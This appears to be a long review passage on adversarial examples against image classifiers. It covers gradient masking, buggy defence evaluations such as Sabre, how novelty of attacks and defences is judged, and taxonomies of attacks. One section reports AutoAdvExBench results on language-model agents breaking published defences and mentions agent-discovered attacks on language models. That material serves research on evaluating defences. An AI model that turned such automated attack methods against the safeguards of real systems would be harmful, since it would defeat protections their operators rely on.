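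Black-box attacks are a poor test of random defences because randomness disrupts them too, as it did with noise layers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness to a single draw. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. Once it works, the developer can gradually restore the randomness and track the attack's success rate.

Another suggested check is to run the attack on an undefended copy of the network and on a model already known to be weak. If the attack can't break either of these, its failure against the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

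Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass every test on their checklist and still be useless. Conversely, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't meet every recommendation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to a similar misuse of the 2018 paper's five warning signs, whose absence researchers had begun to treat as proof that a defence didn't mask gradients. They found that the signs don't cover every case, and that defences which inject noise into a network often owe most of their apparent robustness to masking.

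### Sabre

Faulty evaluations kept appearing after the checklist. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and that evaluations that lacked rigour have often held it back.

One example is Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters an image's frequencies and then reconstructs the image. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted it for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that Sabre's evaluation had clear signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

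Reviewers could have suspected this without running any code. In a blog post on the same day, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini pointed out that the paper made mathematically impossible claims and that its figures showed the evaluation had gone wrong.

Carlini had told Diallo and Patras about the bug before publishing. They responded by adding to the defence a component that the accepted paper didn't describe. This component contained a second bug, and changing one more line broke the defence again. Carlini also broke the later revisions, bringing the total to four breaks.

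Athalye and colleagues anticipated this situation in 2018, writing that if developers change a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack must take the new version into account. Otherwise a developer can keep adding parts until a particular attack stops working, which shows only that the attack no longer matches the defence.

The revisions also matter for any claim of novelty. If the added component had held up, that would have been evidence for the component, not for the filtering and reconstruction that the conference had accepted as new.

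### What the nearest predecessor reveals

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that there are already so many defences that a completely new idea is highly unlikely. An attack that broke an earlier defence will probably also break a similar new one, and existing, unmodified attacks have broken many defences. Developers should therefore look for the closest earlier defence and the attack that broke it, both to credit earlier work and to test their own defence.

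ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, deletes a large share of the pixels at random, then fills the gaps by estimating the missing entries of a matrix. Tramèr and colleagues initially found it "too similar to previously broken defenses". One of these, by Guo, Rana and colleagues, also deleted random pixels, but filled the gaps by making the picture smooth. Athalye and colleagues had broken it by combining BPDA and EOT.

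The original evaluation of ME-Net used BPDA but didn't average gradients over the defence's randomness. Tramèr and colleagues added this step, averaging 40 gradients at each iteration of the attack. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 15%. For ME-Net combined with adversarial training, it fell from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%.

The argument from similarity correctly predicted that ME-Net would break, but not that its classifier would keep some accuracy when attacked without the preprocessing. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't push that accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary network's usually falls to zero. Training on incomplete, reconstructed pictures seems to have made the classifier slightly robust. They left open whether a stronger attack would remove this robustness.

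Four years later, Sabre's evaluation repeated the omission by leaving out the attack that had broken ME-Net, another defence that degrades the picture and then rebuilds it.

A defence can also work even though it closely resembles one that failed. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues differs from earlier versions mainly in using PGD instead of FGSM to make the training images. The change matters because training on a weak attack such as FGSM can teach a network to mask its gradients near each image, so that FGSM fails while stronger attacks succeed. Training on PGD images addresses this weakness. The resulting defence withstood the attacks of 2018 and lost only about three percentage points to AutoAttack in 2020.

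It therefore matters whether the new defence keeps the part that the earlier attack exploited. ME-Net kept the random deletion and the step that blocks the gradient, while PGD training replaced the weak attack. A developer can check this by running the predecessor's attack on the new defence. If the attack fails, the developer should identify the difference that stops it and design a new attack against that difference. If the defence withstands the new attack too, that difference is the best candidate for what is new about the defence.

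*Shared Vulnerabilities* measures how well attacks transfer between similar defences. It computed PGD perturbations against a single diffusion purifier, averaging over its randomness, and tried the resulting images on eight other purifiers that use blurring, noise, compression or diffusion. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the purifiers fed the same classifier, which makes this easier than attacking an unknown system. But the shared classifier can't fully explain the transfer, because perturbations computed against weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion purifiers. The experiments did not test transfer between different families of defence, such as from purification to adversarial training.

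The argument also depends on the earlier break being valid. One recent defence combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image, and a 2024 paper reported breaking it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the attack code let perturbations reach 160/255, twenty times the stated limit of 8/255. That is about 0.63, more than the 0.5 needed to turn any image grey, so success at that size does not show that the defence fails within the limit. With the limit enforced, the defence kept some robustness. Attack code therefore needs the same scrutiny as defence code, starting with a check that every perturbed image is within the limit.

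### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this analysis. It gives an AI agent the code of a published image defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to attack. The agent succeeds if it reduces the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

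Finding usable defences was hard. A search that began with more than 600,000 papers found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of this code still didn't run after a few hours of work. The final set contained 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking defences.

They deliberately included only a few kinds of adversarial training. Dozens of variants differ in ways that matter for training but not for attacks, so an attack on one would very likely work on the others. They use the argument from similarity again here, to decide which defences count as different.

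The agent gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, attacks it with FGSM and then extends the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, got 31 of the 51 published defences to run and made 22 differentiable. It completed FGSM on 13 and PGD on 11. When masked gradients stopped PGD, the agent never found the right fix. It also broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because it kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

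Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results in the conference version of the paper. The table combines the two versions.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Some of the defences had already been broken by published attacks, which a model might have memorised. This probably didn't matter much, because giving the agent the earlier attack paper barely improved its success.

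These rates are for models released in 2024 and 2025, so they probably underestimate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026), which studies attacks on language models rather than image classifiers, reports that AI agents found attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, survive such a search.

An agent's attack is cheap enough to be practical, costing between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of AutoAdvExBench. If an attack succeeds within the perturbation budget, it proves the defence can be broken, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence works, because the agent may never have got the defence to run.

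## What counts as a new method

ME-Net closely resembled a defence that had already failed, but it filled in the missing pixels differently. Whether that makes it a new method depends on what has to be new. There are at least five possibilities:

| What is new | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | the attacker wants, knows or may change something different | altering embeddings on their way from a client to a server |
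| Mechanism | a different procedure finds or counters the perturbation | DeepFool's jumps to the boundary of a linear approximation |
| Combination | the parts are old, but nobody had joined them | MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to an iterative attack |
| Capability | the method does something that earlier ones couldn't | one universal perturbation that fools a network on most images |
| Explanation or finding | people learn why something works or fails | the discovery that seven defences relied on masked gradients |

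A method can be new even if all its parts are old. MI-FGSM was new because it combined iterative FGSM, an existing attack, with momentum, which developers had long used to train networks.

New threat models need care because they can make an attack look stronger than it is. In their 2019 advice on evaluating defences, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. An attack that succeeds with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is useful research, but it doesn't break the defence as claimed, because that budget allows an ℓ2 length of up to 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. A threat model can also be new but pointless. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists.

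### New, first, important and effective

Novelty is different from priority, which is about who had the idea first. Even if the teams behind Random Self-Ensemble and the similar design by Lecuyer and colleagues had the idea independently, only one team can have priority. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, tells its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper solely because a similar idea has already appeared in an unreviewed preprint. This protects people who had the same idea at the same time, but it doesn't make the idea new when it appears again.

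A small change can be important. PGD differs from BIM by a random start, yet the robust training that Mądry and colleagues built around it became the standard defence. Effectiveness is also separate from novelty. Running an old attack for more steps may make it stronger without any new idea. Several later attacks in the same group as MI-FGSM used the gradient in new ways but had lower success rates.

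Hindsight also distorts judgements of novelty. In *Novelty in Science*, Black (2022) points out that a good idea often seems obvious once someone has explained it. Black therefore wants reviewers to judge an idea by what people knew before it existed.

### The usual argument and its weak points

The usual case for a new attack or defence in this field has four premises:

1. The method perturbs a space that earlier methods did not.
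2. No earlier method did the same thing under another name.
3. The difference changes what the attacker can reach or what the defence removes.
4. The effect survives a fair comparison.

The conclusion is that the method is new in substance.

A new space is weak evidence that a method is new, because new spaces are easy to find. A network with 50 layers has 50 embeddings, and an attacker who may perturb any set of layers has more than a quadrillion sets to choose from. Nobody has attacked most of them, but picking one at random would hardly be a discovery. A method can also be new without using a new space. Attacks using Croce and Hein's DLR loss change the same pixels, under the same limit on perturbation size, as attacks using cross-entropy, but they exposed weaknesses that cross-entropy had missed.

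It is harder to establish whether an earlier method did the same thing, because a search can find a predecessor but can't prove that there isn't one. Searching is even harder when one technique has several names. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) describes a program that rates the novelty of research proposals by looking for related work. It gave 9.79 out of 10 to a proposal to use "probabilistic opinion pooling" for answering questions. Human experts gave the proposal 5.67, because they recognised a classical technique, usually called linear opinion pooling, in a new setting. The program didn't match the two names. A search for earlier attacks could fail in the same way, because similar methods may be called "latent", "feature" or "embedding" attacks.

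Such searches can be incomplete. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checked reviewers' novelty claims against papers retrieved from an academic search engine. The search recovered only 34% of the works the reviewers had cited, and researchers who audited it judged the evidence sufficient for just 17% of the claims. Claims that a paper was novel still received more support than claims that it wasn't. Finding no close match counts in favour of novelty, but showing that a paper isn't novel requires finding a specific earlier paper.

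Whether a method counts as new also depends on how finely one describes it. If a method is described as adding noise to hidden layers, it matches work from 2015, but the same method may have no precedent before this year if the description includes the noise's covariance and its position after the seventh block. Writing the old and new methods as equations removes differences in naming, but someone still has to decide which differences between the equations matter.

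The premise about reach is too strict. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM can reach exactly the same images, but they produce different ones, and MI-FGSM's transfer better to other models. The premise also excludes adversarial training, which removes nothing from an image. The test should instead be whether the difference between two methods changes which perturbations the attacker finds, or which ones still fool the defended model.

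A fair comparison measures effectiveness, and a new idea may lose its first comparison to an old one that many people have tuned. CVPR tells reviewers that failing to beat the best accuracy on a benchmark is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. Adversarial training on FGSM images was a weak defence, but the same idea later worked with PGD. A fair comparison is still the best evidence that the difference between two methods has any effect.

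Only the premise about earlier methods is therefore essential to novelty. The other three help show that the novelty matters. A method that satisfies all four has a strong case, but one that perturbs a familiar space or performs no better than its predecessor may still be new.

### Five thought experiments

Suppose a network scales every embedding to length 1. An established attack maximises the squared distance between the original and altered embeddings, while a new paper maximises the angle θ between them and calls this "angular dispersion". For embeddings of length 1, distance and angle rank every pair identically, as do the losses of FARE and Sim-CLIP, so the two gradients always point in the same direction. If both attacks use only the gradient's sign and begin at the same random start, they take identical steps and produce the same image. The new formula is therefore not a new method,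 even if it was developed independently.

**An old attack in new coordinates.** Suppose an attacker replaces two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with their scaled sum and difference:

w₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and w₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

This is a two-pixel version of working with frequencies. Let the gradient with respect to the pixels be (3, 1). There are three cases:

- With an ℓ2 budget and steps of fixed length along the gradient, nothing changes. The transformation preserves lengths and angles, so each step in w corresponds to the same step in x.
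- With an ℓ∞ pixel budget and sign steps of size α, the search changes. The pixel attack raises both pixels by α. The gradient in w is about (2.8, 1.4), so the other attack raises both w₁ and w₂ by α, which raises x₁ by 1.41α and leaves x₂ alone. Both attacks are still looking for the best image in the same set.
- If the attacker also moves the ℓ∞ limit from the pixels to w, the set itself changes. A limit of 0.1 on w₁ and w₂ allows x₁ to change by 0.14, which a pixel budget of 0.1 forbids.

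The same change of coordinates can therefore produce exactly the old attack, a new search method, or a new threat model, and the description "works in the frequency domain" fits all three.

A new method may combine two known parts. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time, and two known improvements raise this to 50% and 48% when added separately. If both together give 58%, the combination is new, but each part does only what it did before. If they give 70%, or only 45%, the parts affect each other in a way that needs explaining, and the explanation may be the more valuable contribution. Lee and Kim found, for example, that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it less robust. A combination can also open up a research area. Black's early work led to new theory and practical algorithms by connecting two well-established fields: robust statistics, which limits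 the influence of outliers, and Markov random fields, which model how neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

Running PGD on a new type of classifier, with nothing else changed, measures that classifier using an existing attack. The finding may be important, but the method isn't new. CLIP is a less simple case because an attacker can move an image's embedding towards that of a chosen sentence. This is a new kind of target, even though the attack uses the same gradient steps.

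A new proof can give a known defence a new capability, and perhaps a new explanation, without a new mechanism. Suppose a theorem guarantees the label of a randomised smoothing defence within an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, and someone then proves that the guarantee holds within 0.64. The defence and its robust accuracy under any attack stay the same, but the defender can now rule out successful attacks with perturbations between 0.3 and 0.64.

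### How much novelty reviewers ask for

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, both told reviewers in 2026 that originality doesn't necessarily require an entirely new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Both also ask reviewers whether a paper explains the reasoning behind a new combination of techniques. ICML also accepts originality that comes from a real-world application or from removing restrictive assumptions in earlier theory. Its reviewers score originality separately from soundness, presentation and significance.

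NeurIPS adjusts the standard to the type of paper. A theory paper can be original through a new proof technique and needs no experiments, so the larger radius in the last thought experiment could qualify. A paper that applies existing methods to a practical problem should analyse why they work or fail there, so running PGD on one more classifier wouldn't be enough by itself. The standard is higher for papers that present a bold concept or a negative result. A negative result has to contradict a widely held belief. The 2018 finding that most of a conference's new defences relied on masked gradients did so, but showing the same thing for one more rounding defence in 2026 probably wouldn't.

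CVPR's 2026 training material can be read as judging a small change by what it achieves. It warns against a "novelty fallacy", which includes accepting a paper just because it is novel and rejecting one just because it makes a small change. The small change it defends brings insight and strong results with less computation. It also offers, as a model of good reviewing, a weak rejection for "limited novelty". In that example, the paper's training procedure differs from its predecessor's, but the method performs about as well, and the reviewer dismisses the difference as an implementation detail rather than a conceptual contribution. CVPR also has a new Findings Track for sound papers whose novelty is more incremental.

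The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) goes furthest by barring reviewers from rejecting a paper because its method isn't "novel enough". Its *Acceptance Criteria* require a paper to support its claims with convincing evidence and to have findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. But its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out papers that wrongly claim to be new compared with published work. TMLR could therefore accept a careful study of the "angular dispersion" attack that identified it as the older attack, but not a paper that presented it as a discovery.

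Black mainly complains that reviewers mistake complexity, difficulty and technical detail for novelty. If a paper changes one term in a loss and nobody had thought of doing so before, Black considers the change "ipso facto novel". Carlini and Wagner's attack gives this some support, since its improvement came from the new loss and not from the tanh substitution, which looks more inventive.

Taken literally, though, Black's rule would also make multiplying a loss term by 1.37 novel if nobody had done it before. To avoid this, Black distinguishes simple ideas from trivial ones, and suggests that a simple idea that beats the state of the art is probably not trivial. That test is risky for defences because their reported performance can be wrong. A reviewer who relied on it would have credited Sabre, and many of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, with an important idea.

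Asking what a paper teaches is a better filter than requiring technical originality, which is easy to satisfy by adding parts. The case for requiring it is strongest in a crowded field, since over a hundred transfer attacks are available and one more adjustment to the gradient may teach readers nothing. But Black reports that students propose making ideas look more complex to please reviewers, and a one-line change can teach something even when a more complicated method does not. *How should novelty be valued in science?* similarly proposes putting less emphasis on novelty and more on predictive power. In this field, that would favour a paper that correctly predicted which defences an attack would break.

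### How well reviewers agree about novelty

Experts often disagree about how novel an idea is. *Navigating Ideation Space* analysed expert ratings of 98 research ideas on a ten-point scale. Two experts gave the same idea the same score 19.6% of the time, and their scores differed by 1.8 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha was around 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

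The program's ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average. *Navigating Ideation Space* describes this as close to the highest correlation possible given the experts' disagreement, but the limit is probably higher, because an average of several experts is more reliable than any one of them. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.25, for example, a perfect judge of novelty would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between a language model's scores and expert ratings of 98 proposals. Those proposals were also used in setting up the system, so it may do worse on new ones.

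Reviewers of finished papers agree somewhat more often, at least on a coarser question. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) studied 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. Two reviewers of the same paper reached the same conclusion about its novelty 62.8% of the time. Some reviewers disagreed because they were judging different things. For one paper, half of the reviewers looked at the method and the others at the application, and they came to opposite conclusions. In another case, only the reviewers who knew the history of protein design recognised that a technique was old.

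Afzal and colleagues also built a system that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to find related papers and compare them with the submission. It agreed with human reviewers 75.3% of the time, more often than the reviewers agreed with each other. This doesn't show that it judges novelty better, because GPT-4.1 also rewrote the human assessments in a uniform style and decided whether the conclusions matched. A system that comments on every aspect of a paper can also partly agree with two reviewers who disagree with each other. Its verdict was more favourable than the human one in 16.3% of cases and less favourable in 3.0%. When three doctoral students compared its assessments with human ones, they preferred the system's in 36% of cases and judged 41% to be ties.

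Other automated reviewers differ widely in how readily they call work new. Phan and colleagues found that one, SEA, described the contribution as novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview. In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,684 papers and concluded that the models had a limited understanding of novelty. But they gave the models only what each paper's introduction said about its contribution, without the earlier literature, so the models had to rely on memory, as a human expert would have had to.

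Reviewers also disagree about papers' overall merit. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates a correlation of only 0.19 between two reviewers' underlying overall judgements of the same ICLR 2027 paper. At journals, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers did not disagree more about more novel manuscripts, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty*.

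More specific instructions may help reviewers judge novelty. NeurIPS asks reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty to cite references and point to the existing mechanisms in them, and CVPR also requires references for any claim that something "has been done before". In experiments by Afzal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with human conclusions only 24.7% of the time with a simple prompt, but 71.5% of the time with detailed instructions that included comparing each claimed contribution with the most similar earlier work. Afzal and colleagues did not test whether the same instructions would make human reviewers agree more with one another.

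## Sorting methods by their components

A reviewer has to find a new method's closest predecessor among thousands of papers before comparing the two. Surveys help by sorting methods into categories, but methods in the same category share only the property the survey sorted by, such as the attacker's access to the model, the part of the algorithm that changed, or the stage at which a defence acts.

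### By access and goal

Guo and colleagues give each attack four labels: what the attacker knows, whether the method optimises each image or uses a generative model, whether it is targeted, and whether it changes pixels, physical objects or internal representations. These labels are useful for stating a threat model, but they are too coarse for judging novelty because FGSM, PGD and APGD all get the same four.

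*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks more finely, by whether the attacker can query the target model, what each query returns (the label, the top few scores or all the scores), how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. These criteria form a grid of 24 cells, 12 of which contained no attacks. Researchers had designed only one attack specifically for services that return the top few scores, although many commercial services work this way.

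An attack can be the best ever designed for its cell and still be worse than one designed for a stricter cell. One example comes from a nearly empty cell, in which the service returns only the top label and its score. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which normally uses every score, to this setting. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, it clearly beat the one earlier attack for this setting, but it mostly lost to SignFlip, which needs only the label and so works here too. They conclude that there is plenty of room for better attacks in this setting.

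### By the part that changes

An iterative transfer attack repeatedly feeds an image to a surrogate model, computes a loss, takes the gradient and uses it to change the pixels. Zhao and colleagues define four classes by which part of this calculation an attack modifies, and a fifth for attacks that train a generator. Wang and colleagues first separate targeted from untargeted attacks, then use six classes that mostly correspond to those five.

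| What the attack changes | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| how it turns gradients into a step | gradient stabilisation | gradient-based |
| the image it feeds to the surrogate | input augmentation | input transformation-based |
| the loss | feature disruption | advanced objective function |
| the surrogate | surrogate refinement | model-related |
| the number of surrogates | no separate class | ensemble-based |
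| it trains a network to produce perturbations | generative modelling | generation-based |

Zhao and colleagues say their classes don't overlap because they assign each attack by the technique its developers claimed as their key contribution. An attack's class therefore depends partly on how its developers presented their work. TAP, for example, combines the output loss, a distance between features and a term that smooths the perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues put it under feature disruption. A later attack that borrowed only the smoothing term could end up in a different class from TAP, its closest predecessor.

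The two schemes disagree about variance tuning, which adjusts the gradient at the current image x using the gradients at random points x′ around it. Zhao and colleagues treat the random points as noisy copies of the image and call this input augmentation. Wang and colleagues call it gradient-based, because it corrects the gradient. But as they write the update, the two descriptions fit the same calculation:

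∇L(x) + [average of ∇L(x′) − ∇L(x)] = average of ∇L(x′)

The gradient at x cancels, which leaves the average gradient over noisy copies. (If an implementation reuses the correction from the previous step, the terms cancel only approximately.) Here is variance tuning under each scheme, including the earlier three questions about what an attack optimises, what it limits and where it measures success:

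| Scheme | Where variance tuning belongs |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | black-box, gradient-based, untargeted, pixel space |
| Suya and colleagues | no queries, with a pretrained surrogate whose training data match the target's |
| Zhao and colleagues | input augmentation |
| Wang and colleagues | untargeted, gradient-based |
| The three questions | pixels, pixels, output |

MI-FGSM would get the same entry with or without variance tuning in every row except the one for Zhao and colleagues. Most of these schemes therefore can't show what variance tuning adds.

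The classes can also separate attacks that share an idea. MIG and TAIG both replace the ordinary gradient with an integrated gradient, the path average that NAA also uses, but Wang and colleagues list MIG as gradient-based and TAIG as an advanced objective function. They also list DHF as model-related and ILPD as an advanced objective function, though both mix in features of unaltered images. A reviewer who compared any of these attacks only with others in its class would miss a closely related attack.

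Two attacks in the same class may have little in common. The gradient-based class includes MI-FGSM, which adds up past gradients, and MEF, which looks for regions where the loss is flat.

### By the stage at which a defence acts

Zhao and colleagues sort the defences they tested into input pre-processing, purification networks, adversarial training and "practical systems". Pre-processing and purification act on an image before the classifier sees it, while adversarial training acts when the developer trains the network. "Practical systems" contains Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose design is secret, and PubDef, a network trained on adversarial images computed with 24 public models. PubDef would belong with adversarial training if every category were based on when a defence acts.

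Feature denoising is harder to classify. Its blocks filter the feature maps during both training and prediction, but Zhao and colleagues list it under adversarial training. The ablation by Xie and colleagues supports this choice because the blocks accounted for only a small part of the network's gain over the earlier method. Li, Cheng and colleagues sort random defences by where the noise enters the network. Sorting filters by where they act would put feature denoising next to BlurNet, which also smooths feature maps. This grouping would reflect how feature denoising works, but it would be a poor guide to where its robustness comes from.

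### Eight attacks taken apart

Putting an attack in a category identifies only one part that it changes. Sheatsley and colleagues instead described each attack by listing all its parts, which they divided into a "surface" and a "traveler". The surface turns the model's derivatives into a direction for changing the image, and the traveler moves the image in that direction.

| | Part | Options |
|---|---|---|
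| Surface | loss | cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's loss, DLR, or none (just the true class's logit) |
| Surface | saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Surface | norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Traveler | random restart | on or off |
| Traveler | change of variables (tanh) | on or off |
| Traveler | optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's or FAB's |

A saliency map reweights the derivatives to favour some pixels over others. The norm determines the form of each step. The step uses the gradient's sign for ℓ∞ and the gradient scaled to length 1 for ℓ2, while for ℓ0 it changes only the entry with the largest derivative.

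In these terms, PGD consists of cross-entropy, no saliency map, ℓ∞, a random restart, no change of variables and plain gradient steps. Removing the restart gives BIM, while keeping it and switching to APGD's optimiser gives APGD. Combining all the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight of these are well known, and Sheatsley and colleagues describe the other 568 as previously unexplored. This overstates their novelty, because researchers already used one of them, PGD with an ℓ2 step.

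They ran all 576 attacks on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the budget each one needed to reduce accuracy below 1%. About half never reduced it that far. The table compares the best combination for each norm with the best of the known attacks. There are 192 attacks per norm, and the budgets are on a normalised scale.

| Norm | Best combination | Its budget | Best known attack | Its rank | Its budget |
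|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | DLR with Adam | 0.10 | JSMA | 30 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2 | DLR with APGD's optimiser | 0.12 | Carlini and Wagner | 69 | 0.24 |
| ℓ∞ | cross-entropy with DeepFool's saliency map and APGD's optimiser | 0.22 | APGD with DLR | 17 | 0.24 |

Most of the largest apparent advance, the ℓ2 winner's halving of the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack, comes from comparing an established attack with an older one. The winner is APGD with the DLR loss, an ℓ2 step and no restart. The version with a restart ties with it at 0.12, and AutoAttack already ran APGD under ℓ2 budgets. The ℓ0 winner doesn't stand out either, because six other combinations match its 0.10.

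Sheatsley and colleagues also asked whether any one attack was always best. Suppose attack A leaves a model with 40% accuracy at a small budget and 20% at a large one, while attack B leaves it with 60% and 5%. Picking the better attack at each budget would give 40% and 5%, which neither attack achieves alone. Sheatsley and colleagues call this ideal the Pareto Ensemble Attack, and score each real attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the ideal one. In some tests, they also included computing time in the budget.

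None of the 576 attacks matched the ideal across all budgets. The rankings also changed with the dataset and with how the model was trained. The CIFAR-10 rankings did not carry over to any of the other six datasets, which included network traffic and malware as well as images. In one ℓ2 test on MNIST, the ten attacks that ranked best on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one.

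Even the definition of success affects the ranking. DeepFool and FAB cut MNIST accuracy sharply with almost no perturbation, but neither got it below 1%, so they ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 in the ℓ2 comparison.

### What an untried combination is worth

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Adding a fifth loss to the list above would create 144 more attacks. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 iterative transfer attacks, which fall into four classes. There are 845 ways to combine two or more of these with at most one from each class, though some of the attacks wouldn't be compatible with each other. Finding an untried combination therefore takes no insight, and being untried is weak evidence that a combination is new in substance.

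Beating a known attack is not always strong evidence either. On MNIST, 68 of the 189 new ℓ2 combinations beat both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so a combination picked at random would have had a 36% chance of beating two of the best-known attacks in the field. Only 11 of the 188 new ℓ∞ combinations, or 6%, needed a smaller budget than APGD with DLR, a stronger baseline. But a developer who tried 20 random combinations would still have had about a 70% chance of finding at least one that did.

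One objection is that trying combinations can teach us which parts matter, as it did in the experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues. Removing only the saliency map from JSMA reduced the budget it needed from 0.17 to 0.12, and replacing the map with DeepFool's reduced it to 0.13. This is striking because the map is JSMA's distinctive idea, although Sheatsley and colleagues had modified the original map to ignore the target class and the direction of the change.

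They also ran 1,690 statistical comparisons between options for the same component. The change of variables did worse in all 86 significant comparisons that included it, which agrees with Carlini and Wagner's own test of the tanh substitution. Using no saliency map was better in 131 of 187 significant comparisons.

Some results depended on the model. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of paired comparisons on adversarially trained networks, 45 percentage points more often than on ordinary networks. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this is because the adversarially trained networks were themselves trained with cross-entropy.

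Combinations can be informative, but these lessons came from comparing attacks that differ in one part. They would have been just as valuable if every combination had already been published. A paper that proposes a single untried combination without such comparisons doesn't provide these lessons.

Some combinations also take work to build. DeepFool, for example, has no loss to swap, so Sheatsley and colleagues had to rewrite its step to the decision boundary as a saliency map before they could combine it with APGD's optimiser. Working out how two methods fit together can be a contribution, even if anyone could then list the resulting combinations.

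### Letting a program choose the parts

Programs can now search for combinations of components. Sheatsley and colleagues describe an early example from 2021, Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for an adaptive attack by greedily picking a base attack such as PGD, then pairing it with a loss and extras such as a random restart.

Two attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues search for combinations of image transformations. AITL trains a network to choose the combination for each image, and L2T learns a new one at every iteration. L2T had the second-highest average success rate of the 19 attacks in its class, so automated choice works well. But a program that chooses from a fixed list of components can't find new ones.

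*L-AutoDA* (2024) uses large language models and evolutionary algorithms to design decision-based attacks. A language model can propose steps that are not on a predefined list, so the resulting attack might contain something new. As with an attack designed by a person, someone has to read the algorithm to check whether it contains a step that earlier attacks lack.

An evolutionary algorithm can search for adversarial images rather than for new attack methods. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) evolves the latent codes of a GAN to find images that fool a classifier, while the attack method stays the same. The paper presents two new fitness functions, the scores that decide which codes survive, as its advance over earlier work. Classified by component, these are new losses for an existing kind of search.

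Automated search could also help test whether an attack is novel. If a program finds the attack using only components published before it, the attack probably didn't need a new idea. If the program's list of components was compiled after the attack was published, the program may find the attack only because someone has already added its new component to the list.

### Telling attacks apart by their images

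Attacks can be compared by the images they produce as well as by descriptions of their algorithms. Zhao and colleagues applied 24 attacks (PGD and 23 transfer attacks) to 500 photographs. They trained a network to identify which attack had produced an image, using 400 altered images from each attack, then tested it on the other 100 from each. The network identified the correct attack 60.43% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing, and the correct category of attack 75.61% of the time.

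Accuracy was perfect for attacks that train a generator, and lowest for the input augmentation attacks and for PI, a close relative of MI-FGSM. A separate classifier that saw only the target model's five highest-ranked labels for each image was right 18.5% of the time. Some attacks are obvious even from these labels. For example, the target model labelled almost every image from CDA, one of the generator attacks, as a "harp".

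Zhao and colleagues take the results as a sign that their categories are reliable. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence for this than the higher accuracy for categories, which isn't evidence by itself because confusing two attacks from the same category no longer counts as a mistake. If both accuracy figures come from the same network, about 38% of its mistakes stayed within the right category, compared with 16% if they had been spread evenly over the other attacks. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of images also generally judged attacks from the same category to look more alike.

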